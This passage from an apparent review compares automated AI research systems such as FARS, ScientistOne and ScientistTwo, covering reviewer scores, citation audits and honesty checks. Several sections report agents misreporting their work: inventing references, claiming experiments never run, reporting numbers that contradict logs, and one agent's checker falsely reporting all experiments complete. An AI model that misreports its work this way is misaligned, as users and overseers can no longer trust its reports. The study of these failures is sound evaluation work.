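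This is some of the best evidence on whether FARS's lead in August came from its design or its underlying model. A language model from early 2026 with brief guidelines can match FARS's automated score, while systems running the older GPT-4o scored far below it. The rivals' older model may therefore account for much of the gap. This isn't proven, because the agents worked on different topics from FARS, and FARS's checks may improve its papers in ways a reviewer can't see from the text.

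*MLReplicate* also gives reason to doubt that a bigger budget leads to better papers. The cheapest and fastest of its six systems did better with human reviewers than the most resource-intensive one, which used 38 times as many input tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Stanford tool on 200 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference. Accepted papers averaged 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, so the average FARS paper scored below the average rejected one. The two groups' averages differed by only 0.25 points with the tool, but by 1.52 with human reviewers. Claude Code's score of 5.45 is therefore weak evidence that its papers are nearly good enough for a conference.

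The written reviews separate the groups more clearly. The researchers read each review and judged whether it favoured acceptance. By that measure, the tool would have accepted 76 percent of the papers ICLR accepted and 52 percent of those ICLR rejected. It would have accepted 41 percent of Claude Code's papers, 22 percent of FARS's, 13 percent of Codex's and 5 percent of Kimi Code's.

The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers again, this time with access to the code, logs and results. Every system's average fell, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The reviewers and their instructions had changed too, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues also checked the papers by hand and found that Kimi Code sometimes reported results for methods it had never run. They concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading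 conference.

FARS papers did not go through this second review, so it is unclear whether FARS would have overtaken Claude Code. Analemma's human reviewers reported integrity violations in 28 percent of FARS papers. That is close to the 31 percent of Claude Code papers that contradict their own files, but the two studies used different definitions.

### ScientistOne and ScientistTwo

Google Cloud AI Research built ScientistOne to make AI-written papers easier to check. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system ties every claim in a draft to a source, such as a line in an experiment log or a retrieved paper. The system then compares the finished text with those sources and rewrites or removes unsupported claims.

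Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers by ScientistOne and 15 by each of four other systems, including The AI Scientist v2 but not FARS. All the papers addressed five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between clouds. The audit made four checks:

- **Scores:** rerun the submitted code and compare the result with the number in the paper.
- **Rules:** look for code that exploits the scoring program instead of solving the problem.
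- **References:** search academic databases for every work cited.
- **Method:** ask a language model several times whether the paper describes what the code does, and take the majority answer.

None of ScientistOne's 337 references were invented, and the audit confirmed its scores in all 12 papers where it could compare them. The paper's description matched the code in 14 of 15 cases. Other systems invented up to 21 percent of their references, and the lowest share of papers with confirmed scores was 42 percent.

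These are good results, but the same team designed the system and the audit around the same idea of evidence. The audit also doesn't assess whether a finding is interesting. ScientistOne matched or beat human experts on all five problems, but each problem came with a program that scored the solution, so the system always had feedback on whether it was improving.

ScientistTwo, which the same group presented in September 2026, starts from a published paper and tries to improve on its results. It tests ideas on a small part of the data, extends the promising ones to the full set, and keeps revising them. Nam and colleagues report that it beat the published results on 86 of 107 problems from recent machine-learning conferences. The average improvement was 25.2 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent, so a few very large gains pull up the average. ScientistTwo picks the best of several ideas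 after seeing their results on the full benchmark, so some of the smaller gains may be due to luck.

ScientistTwo's 86 papers averaged 5.7 with the Stanford tool, compared with 5.00 for FARS. But ScientistTwo received a problem that experts had already found worth publishing, along with a result to beat, while FARS had to find its own questions. The 5.7 average also excludes the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed. ScientistTwo costs an average of $3,765 per problem, more than three times as much as FARS.

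Nam and colleagues report a 72.1 percent acceptance rate for ScientistTwo from the Stanford tool. This figure is not comparable with the 1.8 percent of FARS papers that reached a score of 6, because "accepted" must mean something more lenient than that score. ScientistTwo's average is below 6, and Nam and colleagues count 60 percent of a group of ICLR papers with an average of 5.2 as accepted.

ScientistTwo revises its papers with feedback from ScholarPeer, another automated reviewer. On 49 papers, two rounds of revision raised the average ScholarPeer score from 5.2 to 7.6, but the Stanford score only from 5.6 to 5.7. Nearly all of the score improvement was therefore specific to the reviewer that guided the revisions. However, the Stanford tool's acceptance rate rose from 49 to 69 percent, so the extra experiments probably had some value.

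Google's team also repeated the ScientistOne audit on 49 ScientistTwo papers and found no failures, but ScientistTwo has agents that look for the faults the audit covers and correct them beforehand. Without any of those agents, 19 of 1,840 references were invented and 11 of 50 papers misdescribed their code. The agents clearly help, but the perfect score is little evidence that the papers are free of other faults.

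Nine experienced human reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers written by people. On a scale where 3 means equal quality, they gave ScientistTwo's papers 3.0 overall, 3.5 for choice of baselines and benchmarks, and 2.9 for methods. FARS has no comparable result. If the finding holds up with outside reviewers, ScientistTwo is well ahead of FARS at improving an existing method.

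### Research questions set by scientists

Many research questions have no published result for a system to beat. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. One of the 15 proposals is to measure how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to establish.

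Nine AI agents attempted every problem. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then checked whether each submission was honest and complete and whether it met the scientist's conditions for success. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study that describes the same test, notes that the model had to justify each verdict in writing and point to the evidence.

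None of the 135 submissions passed all three checks, and 114 failed the honesty check. In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded results, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed.

| Agent | Papers passing the honesty check (of 15) | Honesty items passed | Items on the scientist's question passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
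| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 44% |

The result of zero sounds worse than it is, because a paper had to pass every item on its list. An agent with an independent 84 percent chance of passing each item would pass all 20 items on a list only about 3 percent of the time. Some failures concerned paperwork, such as the lack of a file showing that the agent had written its plan before running the experiments. When Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90 percent of the scientist's conditions for success, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed that part.

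GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best contestant, so any bias towards its own work could have improved its ranking, but would not explain why all of its papers failed. The scientists also read papers by three of the other agents without knowing which agent had written them. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and about two-thirds of their criticisms of scientific quality that its checklist covered. No paper passed, so the study can't show whether the judge would correctly pass a successful one.

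Lee and colleagues examined the agents' logs from 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent too readily accepted its own work, which helps explain the failures. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but the program checked against the incomplete schedule. It reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments were missing.

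FARS's Planning stage is a sensible defence against this kind of mistake, because ordinary software works through the plan one item at a time, but it is unknown whether it would have helped on these problems. FARS was also built for research on AI, while most of the 15 problems come from physics, chemistry and materials science.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in FARS's own field, using research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the language model and a separate budget for GPUs. The answers were not online, so the agent could not look them up. Researchers who had written the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

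One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and its grader gave the agent's version 2 out of 6, a rejection. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was prepared for, and the agent's version got 1, a strong rejection.

The agent handled the engineering well. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Its research judgement was much worse. In the personas project, it planned to spend about 42 hours exploring ideas but settled on one after five hours. In both projects, it dropped its most ambitious ideas after small tests and finished with more than half of its language-model budget unspent.

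In the second project, the agent tried six ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in the data. None did better than simpler methods, so the agent concluded that the internals offered no advantage. The grader called this "a huge leap" because six failures do not rule out that another method would work. FARS's negative results are open to the same criticism, since its human reviewers often complained that it used too few datasets.

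Automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of these problems, but the agent usually added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of changing the experiment. The Stanford tool was the most lenient reviewer available. It recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent cited those recommendations in its final reports. FARS's lead was measured with the same tool, so it is not a good reason to think that leading experts in a subject would accept its papers.

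Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex and saw nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model and software probably wasn't the main cause.

They found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. But Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in nine of the 15 papers by the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks and definitions of dishonesty differed, and two projects are too few to show how often the model misreports its work.

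### Mathematical proofs and research papers

While agents were failing these tests, AI companies' internal models were solving some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers the disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) discusses OpenAI's refutation of a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

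These successes are compatible with the failures because a proof is much easier to check than a research paper. Both the refutation and the main result on the Poincaré conjecture have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem, but after that they don't need to trust the model or judge its writing. A model can also make thousands of attempts and discard every one that fails the check.

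Another advantage of a famous conjecture is that mathematicians have already decided it is worth solving. FARS has to choose a question, decide which experiments would answer it, and judge when it has enough evidence, and no program can verify those decisions. In FA0328, for example, software could confirm that FARS had calculated its accuracy figures correctly, but not that two old language models and one set of questions were enough to support a general conclusion.

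ScientistTwo's task falls somewhere between the two. The system can use a benchmark score to check whether its method works better than the published one, but it can't tell from a higher score why the method works better or whether it will work elsewhere. This may be why AI scientists look nearly as capable as human researchers when they have a result to beat, but much weaker when they have to decide what would count as an answer.

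The August benchmark can't show the limits of current AI, because FARS's four rivals used GPT-4o, which was more than two years old by then. Newer models have changed the results of other tests considerably. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 passed the honesty check on none of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and GPT-6 Astra on 11. A system that got a grade of 1 in the August benchmark wrote a poor paper with GPT-4o, but the benchmark doesn't show how well it would do with a model from late 2026, or how well FARS would do if Analemma updated it.
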